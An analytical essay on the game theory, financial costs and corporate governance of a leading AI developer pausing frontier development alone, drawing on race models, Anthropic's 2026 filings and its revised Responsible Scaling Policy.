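Even a leader that knows exactly how far ahead it is may not want to slow down, because every precaution gives its rivals a better chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this problem that economists who study AI races still cite.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't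 care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can win only by choosing one just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower is indifferent when

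*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to undercut it, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so there is a 75 percent chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.05, but that would be worth only 0.05 to it, the same as letting the leader win (a 0.25 chance of an outcome it values at 0.2). If enmity is only 0.2, the same lead lets the leader be completely safe. The follower could still win with a safety level of 0.8, but that would be worth 0.8 to it, the same as the leader's success.

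The formula is easier to interpret in months. Suppose complete safety would take *M* months of extra work, each month adds equally to safety, and the leader is *L* months ahead. Then Δ is *L*/*M*, and the leader spends *L*/*e* months on safety. At the highest enmity (*e* = 1), it spends exactly its lead. At lower enmity it can spend more than its lead and still win, because the follower would rather lose to a fairly safe AI than win with a very dangerous one. For example, if *e* is 0.2, a leader one month ahead could spend five months on safety.

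### More teams and more information

When capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the second team, and that gap tends to shrink as more teams join. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take big risks, and they are less likely to win against many others.

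As in the race models in Bostrom's book, information about capability usually makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In the example above, the chance of disaster would then be 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Information adds risk because teams that learn they are nearly level cut their precautions, and this outweighs the extra care taken by leaders that learn they are far ahead. But public information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot.

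In the model, teams choose their safety level once and agree on exactly how dangerous each choice is, whereas real developers disagree enormously about the danger. The model also leaves out copying, theft and learning from a rival's accidents, and it assumes that the highest score always wins everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. If second place in AI is still worth a lot, the model probably exaggerates the pressure to cut corners.

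### When does a larger lead buy safety?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe, but a larger lead can increase the danger if the follower is desperate. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower holds back unless it catches up, so a large lead keeps the risk down. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, the follower risks deploying the technology before it knows how to make it safe, and the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

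This complicates a pause, because a follower that was too far behind to gamble may come close enough to try. Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology somewhat safer can encourage rivals to use it when they would otherwise have held back. Safety research that a paused leader publishes could therefore reduce risk less than expected, or even increase it.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted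 that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference.

The opponent's behavior mattered more than being ahead. Seeing an opponent choose the unsafe option nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose it in the next round. Players who were ahead tended to be safer, but this effect was weak. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it didn't seem to hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, unlike a disaster that hurts everyone.

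Companies may race because they hope to get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an ideal form of open source, in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each bears all of the danger that its research adds, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Bostrom warned in 2017 that openness could have the opposite effect. The two conclusions differ because the companies in Gan's model share one frontier, so none can win by rushing. Real companies publish late and keep some of their work secret, so Bostrom's warning is closer to present conditions.

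### Would a lone pause only change who is in front?

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, but argued that a pause by one company alone "accomplishes much less". Such a pause would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thought was missing. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

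A company with a lead of only about a month over its nearest American rival would lose first place if it paused for longer. But that matters less if the new leader is nearly as careful as the old one. Suppose the leader has a 40 percent chance of producing safe AI if it races, and the follower has a 35 percent chance. Letting the follower win lowers the chance of safe AI by five percentage points, and the paused company could make up for that if its safety research improved the follower's chances by as much. If the follower's chance were only 10 percent, making up the difference would be much harder.

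The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that rivals would carry on as before. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the follower reduces safety only as much as it must to beat the leader. If the leader in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, irrevocably committed to complete safety, the follower could win with a safety level of just under 0.8. The leader would lose the race, but the chance of disaster would fall from 75 percent to about 20 percent.

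This commitment lowers the leader's own payoff from 0.25 to 0.16. With a lead of only 0.1, however, the leader would do better to stand aside (0.18) than to race (0.125), because a close race forces it to take large risks. Armstrong and colleagues didn't study commitments of this kind. This one works only if the follower believes it and has no other close rival. An American company that took the lead today would still have other companies close behind it.

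*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, argues that when one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off (summarised in Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

Gan's results are less encouraging. In his main example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule made all three move at the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the benefit is much smaller. Gan took the 18 months and the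 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that each company would choose to spend half its computing power on research, so these numbers aren't forecasts.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that whether a leader gains by slowing down can depend on what happens after the follower catches up. In the paper's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable system gets ahead of it. In one example, a leader with a small lead slows to a safe pace until the follower draws level. If both then race, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start. If both instead stay at the safe pace, it earns about 0.370 on the same assumptions.

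The leader therefore loses 1.5 percent by slowing down if the follower doesn't cooperate and gains 7 percent if the follower does. On these numbers, slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of cooperation is more than about one in six. This example is only illustrative, but it assumes the leader cares only about its own profits. A leader that also cared about everyone else who would suffer in a disaster should accept a lower chance of cooperation.

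Fudenberg and Koh also find that keeping AI models secret makes it harder to maintain a safe pace, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. More information usually does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it helps in theirs. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can't reward each other's restraint.

Anthropic was therefore right that one developer pausing alone accomplishes less than a joint pause. But if others respond to a lone pause, it has effects beyond changing who leads.

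### A pause as a signal

Some supporters of a unilateral pause value it less for the time it provides than as a signal to others. They imagine the leader stopping capability work for three months, moving everyone to safety research, letting outsiders verify this, and asking its rivals to join. The pause would make the leader's warnings about AI more credible, because a company that didn't believe its own warnings would be unlikely to give up its lead.

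Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader has seen real evidence of danger. If the leader would pause half the time with such evidence and 5 percent of the time without it, a pause should raise the government's estimate to 71 percent. The leader gives up much less by issuing a public warning. If it would issue one 90 percent of the time with evidence and 60 percent without, a warning should raise the estimate only to 27 percent.

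There is some precedent for a company's caution influencing a government. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 of what its unreleased Mythos model could do pushed the Trump administration into a new role as the industry's gatekeeper. But the model's hacking skills were alarming in themselves, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's decision to withhold it contributed. A company also gives up less by withholding a finished model than by stopping its research.

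A pause would be a weaker signal if people suspected other reasons for it. The company might have paused because a training run failed, or because it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. If a company with no evidence of danger had a 25 percent chance of pausing, instead of 5 percent, the government's estimate would rise only to 33 percent.

The main counter-argument is that a company should wait to pause, because it can probably send this signal only once. If it pauses over a vague concern, finds nothing definite and restarts three months later, few people will take its next pause seriously. A later pause might also have more effect, because more researchers at rival companies would share the concern and the company might have a specific incident to point to. Meanwhile, it can use its position as leader to win over governments and other developers.

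This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it could justify waiting indefinitely, since next year may always be a better time. The company might also have lost first place by then. A follower that pauses gives up less, and people may suspect that it wants to stop a race it is losing.

Opinion shifted toward slowing down during 2026. Axios reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international way of slowing development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh note that Amodei called for slower development in September, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Other companies would have been more likely to join a leader that paused after that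 than one that paused in June, though expressing support is easy.

### Can't a company simply stop?

Other critics think this talk of strategy obscures the fact that a company can stop whenever it likes. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told CNN in June that "all I have is a gas pedal", Quartz reported. Clark was asking for a way to slow the whole industry, but Anthropic already controls its own training runs. The company also had a financial reason to prefer arguments against stopping on its own, since, according to Quartz, it had filed confidentially to go public that same week.

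In August, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, in a letter reprinted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Those calling for a pause are right that stopping is possible, and competitive pressure doesn't excuse a company from explaining why it carries on. But that doesn't settle whether one company stopping alone would make the world safer.

Some of these critics answer that it hardly matters who leads. If capable AI can solve alignment easily, any leader will use it to do so, because no company wants to lose control of its own system. If alignment is extremely hard, even a careful leader will fail. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where alignment takes several months of careful work that only some companies would do. Spending a lead is most useful in those cases.

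Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), suggested that the company with the best model agree not to use it for research on frontier AI, while everyone else could. He said that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but was telling companies that do want one how to behave. His rule would prevent a leader from using its best model to extend its lead, but the frontier could still advance, because followers could use that model to overtake the leader, and whichever company led could keep using the second-best model.

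### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The AI race differs from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. A player who defects against a cooperator in that dilemma keeps the winnings, but a company that wins the AI race and then loses control of its AI gains nothing. Axios nevertheless called the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and the economist Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, likewise wrote that American companies feel locked into one.

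Suppose that, if there is no catastrophe, finishing first is worth 100 to a company, tying is worth 60, and finishing behind is worth 20. A catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone and can happen only if somebody races. The table shows the average value of each outcome.

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Race while the rival stops | Both stop | Both race | Stop while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
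| 10 percent | 90 | 60 | 54 | 18 |
| 60 percent | 40 | 60 | 24 | 8 |

At 10 percent, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a company does better by racing whether its rival stops (90 against 60) or races (54 against 18). At 60 percent, a company prefers to do whatever its rival does. The change happens at 40 percent. Above that, neither company wants to cheat on a joint stop, but each still needs to be confident that the other will stop.

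Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach the same conclusion in a model where stopping is permanent. When the risk is high compared with the profit from further progress, they write, "the problem is coordination, not competition". They begin with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. If both men were sincere, their preferences are those in the table's second row.

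In this situation, a company that stops alone can lead its rival to stop too, provided that the rival sees it quickly. The rival wants to stop, and now knows that it can do so without losing. If the rival is slow to find out, the company that stops first loses ground while the danger continues, so both may race forever. Each would also rather stop second, once it is sure that the other has stopped. If each company thinks the other will probably never stop, neither stops, even if both are willing to.

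Fear of a shared catastrophe therefore doesn't end the race by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which companies race as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds the same when there are more than a certain number of companies. According to Dziuda, a company would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. In the table's second row, both companies would be far better off if both stopped, but a company whose rival races gets 24 by racing and only 8 by stopping.

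Some people nevertheless think the danger is already great enough to justify one company stopping alone. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, also quoted by thezvi, wrote after the OpenAI hacking incident of July 2026 that "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma", because one company's stopping makes it easier for others to stop. He thought it irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a leading company, but added that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. thezvi didn't think the danger had reached that point, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

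Irving's view makes sense if one company's decision can change the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both companies race but 30 percent if only one does, perhaps because that company is no longer in such a hurry. With the values used in the table, stopping alone is then worth 14 and racing is worth 12. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly finds that when the risk is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. The danger in that model comes from the most capable system, so only the leader can reduce it immediately by slowing down, and only while it is still ahead.

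*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a developer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. Companies could act on this argument more easily if they agreed about the danger. A leader that puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent may face a rival that puts it at 10 percent. The leader would stop if its rival did, but the rival sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which it does better by racing whatever the leader does. If the leader stopped alone, the rival would win easily. To change the rival's decision, the leader would have to show it evidence that raised its estimate above 40 percent.

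## What would a pause cost in revenue, investment and staff?

The cost of a pause would depend on what the leader stopped. If it halted research but kept selling its existing models, it would lose almost nothing at first, because customers would keep using what they already have and a finished model might be nearly ready for sale. It would lose sales months later, when the next model was late. If it continued research but withheld a finished model, it would lose sales immediately. It could probably recover most of them after the release, because later models would still arrive on time.

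Stopping a single training run costs little unless that run was going to produce the company's next product. Moving staff and computers to safety work adds little to that cost, because the company would be paying for them anyway.

### One company's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which makes a rough estimate possible. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth had slowed to 47 percent, from 144 percent the quarter before. Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power that it had rented on short contracts, which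 cost much more than its long-term deals. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge and not money spent.)

Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the $895 billion equals about 13 years' revenue. About $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the twelve months after September, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue, and it doesn't include salaries, so Anthropic has to keep growing or draw on its savings.

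The company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and an accompanying private share sale, for a total of about $264 billion.

### A rough price for three months

The estimate below rests on five assumptions:

- Without a pause, revenue would grow by 30 percent a quarter, which is well below the latest figure.
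- All growth comes from new models, so revenue stays flat for a quarter if a new model is a quarter late.
- A model goes on sale about three months after the company finishes it. (The public waited fifteen weeks for a model comparable to Mythos Preview.)
- The company pauses for the first quarter only, then returns to its normal pace, and loses no customers.
- It pays for the same staff and computers whether it pauses or not.

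The table shows revenue in billions of dollars, starting from the $17 billion of the third quarter.

| What the company does | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | Lost over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 22.1 | 28.7 | 37.3 | 48.6 | none |
| Withholds a finished model | 17.0 | 28.7 | 37.3 | 48.6 | 5 |
| Stops research but keeps selling | 22.1 | 22.1 | 28.7 | 37.3 | 26 |
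| Does both | 17.0 | 22.1 | 28.7 | 37.3 | 32 |

Over the whole year, stopping research costs five times as much as withholding a model, because it makes every later model three months late. None of that cost falls during the pause itself. The total would be about $10 billion if growth is 15 percent a quarter and $54 billion if it is 47 percent.

The second assumption probably makes these figures too high, since some growth comes from people finding new uses for models already on sale. The fourth makes them too low if customers leave for a rival.

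The lost profit would also be smaller than the lost revenue, because serving customers takes computing power. If half of each dollar of revenue paid for that computing power, the $26 billion in lost revenue would mean $13 billion in lost profit. But Anthropic orders computing capacity long before it expects to use it, so it might still have to pay for much of the unused capacity.

The total should exclude the cost of idle training computers, because the company would have paid for them without a pause and the table already counts the sales lost by not training on them. The company could also use them during the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that they cost $5 billion a quarter. If the company used two-fifths of them to serve customers and rented that much less capacity elsewhere, it would save about $2 billion, and it could use the rest for safety work. It can't use the same chips for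 both at once, so the cheapest pause would not do the most for safety.

Anthropic could afford to lose $26 billion, which is about a tenth of its savings. Even if it also paid the year's $70.7 billion of commitments entirely out of savings, it would have about $167 billion left. A pause without an end date would be harder to afford, because the company can't pay for its longer commitments unless its revenue grows enormously.

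Continuing development could be expensive too. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could harm its business. The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. At its share price on 20 November, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion. A pause that cost $26 billion would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a company-destroying accident by about two percentage points. If investors reacted by permanently taking a tenth off the company's value, the pause would have to lower that chance by about ten points.

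Staff losses are harder to estimate. Researchers who like building more capable models might leave for a company that is still building them, taking ideas with them. If a tenth of the research staff left and it took a year to replace them, the company would lose more than a month of its whole team's work, on top of the three months it meant to give up. But a company can also lose staff by refusing to slow down, because some researchers care a great deal about safety.

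### Who could stop a pause?

Public shareholders can't vote down a pause at Anthropic. Its seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, and ordinary shareholders split the rest. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the special share was meant to help protect the founders from outside pressure.

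That protection depends on the founders agreeing. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. A pause that split the founders could therefore give public investors a say they don't normally have, at least over the three directors elected by the general vote.

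Shareholders can also sell, which lowers the value of everyone else's shares. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A 25 percent fall would cost each founder about $5 billion on paper, but they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, so only about $1 billion of that loss would be on shares they plan to keep. Employees who hold shares and haven't made such a pledge might mind more.

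Anthropic's cloud partners Amazon and Google own 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of the company, in shares that normally carry no vote. Suppliers get more influence from their contracts than from their shares. For example, the chip company AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and had paid half of that by the time of the listing. Google had a further $10 billion to provide, subject to conditions. If a pause delayed the installation of new chips, Anthropic might have to wait for some of this money. It could avoid the wait by installing the chips anyway and using them for customers.

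The $12.5 billion still to come from those two companies is less than 5 percent of Anthropic's savings, so they couldn't easily force Anthropic to restart within three months. Landlords and lenders can enforce their contracts if Anthropic stops paying, but it would have no need to stop during a short pause. Zinner also points out that suppliers with such rights haven't necessarily used them to apply pressure. Their influence would grow if the pause lasted long enough for Anthropic to need new financing.

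Employees also have a special class of shares, but it carries votes on only a few matters, so their power comes mainly from being able to leave.

### Who could protect one?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors could therefore defend a pause that reduced profits, but they could also decide that continuing is better for humanity, so the duty doesn't require a pause. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this duty, which could make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise capital.

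The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It can't order a pause itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they wanted a pause and the chief executive didn't, they would have to work through the directors they elect or replace them, which might take longer than the lead lasted.

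It isn't clear that the trust would survive such a fight. Before the listing, Fried and Reiter (2026) wrote in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders could end the trust and remove its directors, a power they called a "kill switch". The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's charter at the time and presumed that it was in the trust's agreement, which isn't public. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also described the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

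Anthropic's structure therefore protects a pause fairly well if the founders want one, because outsiders would struggle to overrule them and the trust's directors would have little reason to. It is much less effective at forcing a pause on founders who want to continue.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has stronger powers on paper. It owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all of the business's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Halting a release wouldn't stop research, but Fried and Reiter describe a broader right to block any company action related to safety and security. On that reading, the committee could stop a training run.

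### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors also pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

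People still disagree about the cause. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, while Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently part of it. They argue that the directors got the opposite of what they wanted, because safety-minded researchers later left and OpenAI may have become less safe. They compare this with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried in 2021 to end ice-cream sales in Israel and the territories it controls. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli licensee a permanent right to sell there.

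In both cases, directors had the legal power to act and lost anyway. But the OpenAI board dismissed a popular chief executive with little explanation, which is very different from a chief executive announcing a three-month pause and explaining it to the staff. We can learn from 2023 that a board can't impose a pause on a company whose employees would rather leave, but we can learn little about a pause that those employees support.

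OpenAI has since changed its governance. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its foundation, and an agreement with California's attorney general set out the safety committee's power to halt releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

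These changes may matter less than they seem. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision about whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to step in to stop a release. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that Altman had chosen the current board and that its members were no more constrained than the directors of 2023. The restructuring also did not remove the employees' ability to leave together, which defeated the board in 2023.

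### Do customers punish restraint?

Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers notice when a rival has a better model, and that growth slows as a result. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth largely to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', noting that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million.

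Revenue still grew by 47 percent. It rose by $5.4 billion, compared with about $6.8 billion the quarter before, so growth slowed much less in dollars than in percentage terms. If that slowdown was the cost of a few months with weaker models, the assumption that revenue would stay flat is too pessimistic. But a rival that pulled much further ahead during a pause could take more customers, some of whom might never return.

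The main evidence that restraint needn't hurt a developer comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

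Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the dispute began. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February (*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*) to $965 billion by early June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The dispute clearly didn't drive most customers or investors away, although Anthropic warned in its filing that some customers might delay or cancel purchases because of it.

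Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence about the cost of a pause than it looks. The company gave up some government work but kept improving its models, and private customers lost nothing by staying with it. It also dropped its written promise to pause in the month the dispute began. Investors who bought shares afterwards may have admired the company's principles or simply liked its growth.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is a closer comparison. The company held back its best product for most of the quarter in which its revenue grew by 144 percent. A company can evidently withhold a model for two months without ruining its business. But Anthropic continued its research throughout, and in the earlier estimate, stopping research costs much more than delaying a release.

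### How would investors react to a halt?

Investors reacted calmly to the news of Anthropic's slower growth. When its third-quarter revenue became known in October, prediction markets implied that the company had lost only about 4 percent of its value, according to Mowshowitz. He thought the fall was small because people already knew about a period of problems with its models. In November, investors paid nearly $120 billion for its shares, including the private sale.

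Zinner reports that on 20 November, the day after the listing, the shares traded back near their $83 offer price before closing at $88.91, still 7 percent above it.

Nobody knows how far the shares would fall if Anthropic announced a halt. A halt would slow growth deliberately while the company's spending commitments stayed the same, whereas one slow quarter can look like a temporary setback. It would also contradict what Anthropic has told investors. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails and won't slow down alone. A pause near human-level AI would stop the plan just as it began to work.

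The effect could spread to other companies, because about 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. A pause at one leading developer might lower the share prices of its chip suppliers and cloud partners, and some investors who lost money would probably ask the government to get the developer working again.

However, a lower share price doesn't reduce the money a company has already raised. If its shares halved, Anthropic could still pay its bills during a three-month pause, though it would find it harder to keep staff whom it pays partly in shares. The fall would matter much more if the company had to sell new shares or borrow soon afterwards. A pause is therefore cheapest just after a company has raised money.

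## What have developers promised about slowing down?

A company that promises to pause under certain conditions should find pausing easier, because its investors and staff will have known it might happen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made such promises, mostly in their safety frameworks. The wording matters because most of these promises depend on what rivals do.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

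Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

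The promise applied whether Anthropic was ahead or behind, but it had an escape clause. At first, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The much broader second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if even one other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, though, and many people thought the promise was binding.

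Anthropic dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by leading state hackers (RAND's SL4) is now among the recommendations. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

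### Why did Anthropic drop it?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards by itself.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. This is a bad sign for any plan to pause near human-level AI, because the company would also have to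 recognise when it had reached a threshold.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2022 scenario featured the cautious company Magma, led the rewrite of the policy.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. Admitting to a high risk in a report and releasing the model anyway won't have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

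Williams and Freund became more positive after a closer look, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They concluded that it was better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a commitment it wouldn't honor. They also liked that Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. But Anthropic sets those goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund also thought it should do more to push for regulation if collective action was really the problem.

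Other critics have been harsher. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. The organisers gave the dropped promise as one reason.

Anthropic has met some of the Roadmap's goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), on 6 October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. This is some evidence that non-binding goals can work, but meeting this one didn't require Anthropic to give up any of its lead.

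### What does Anthropic still promise?

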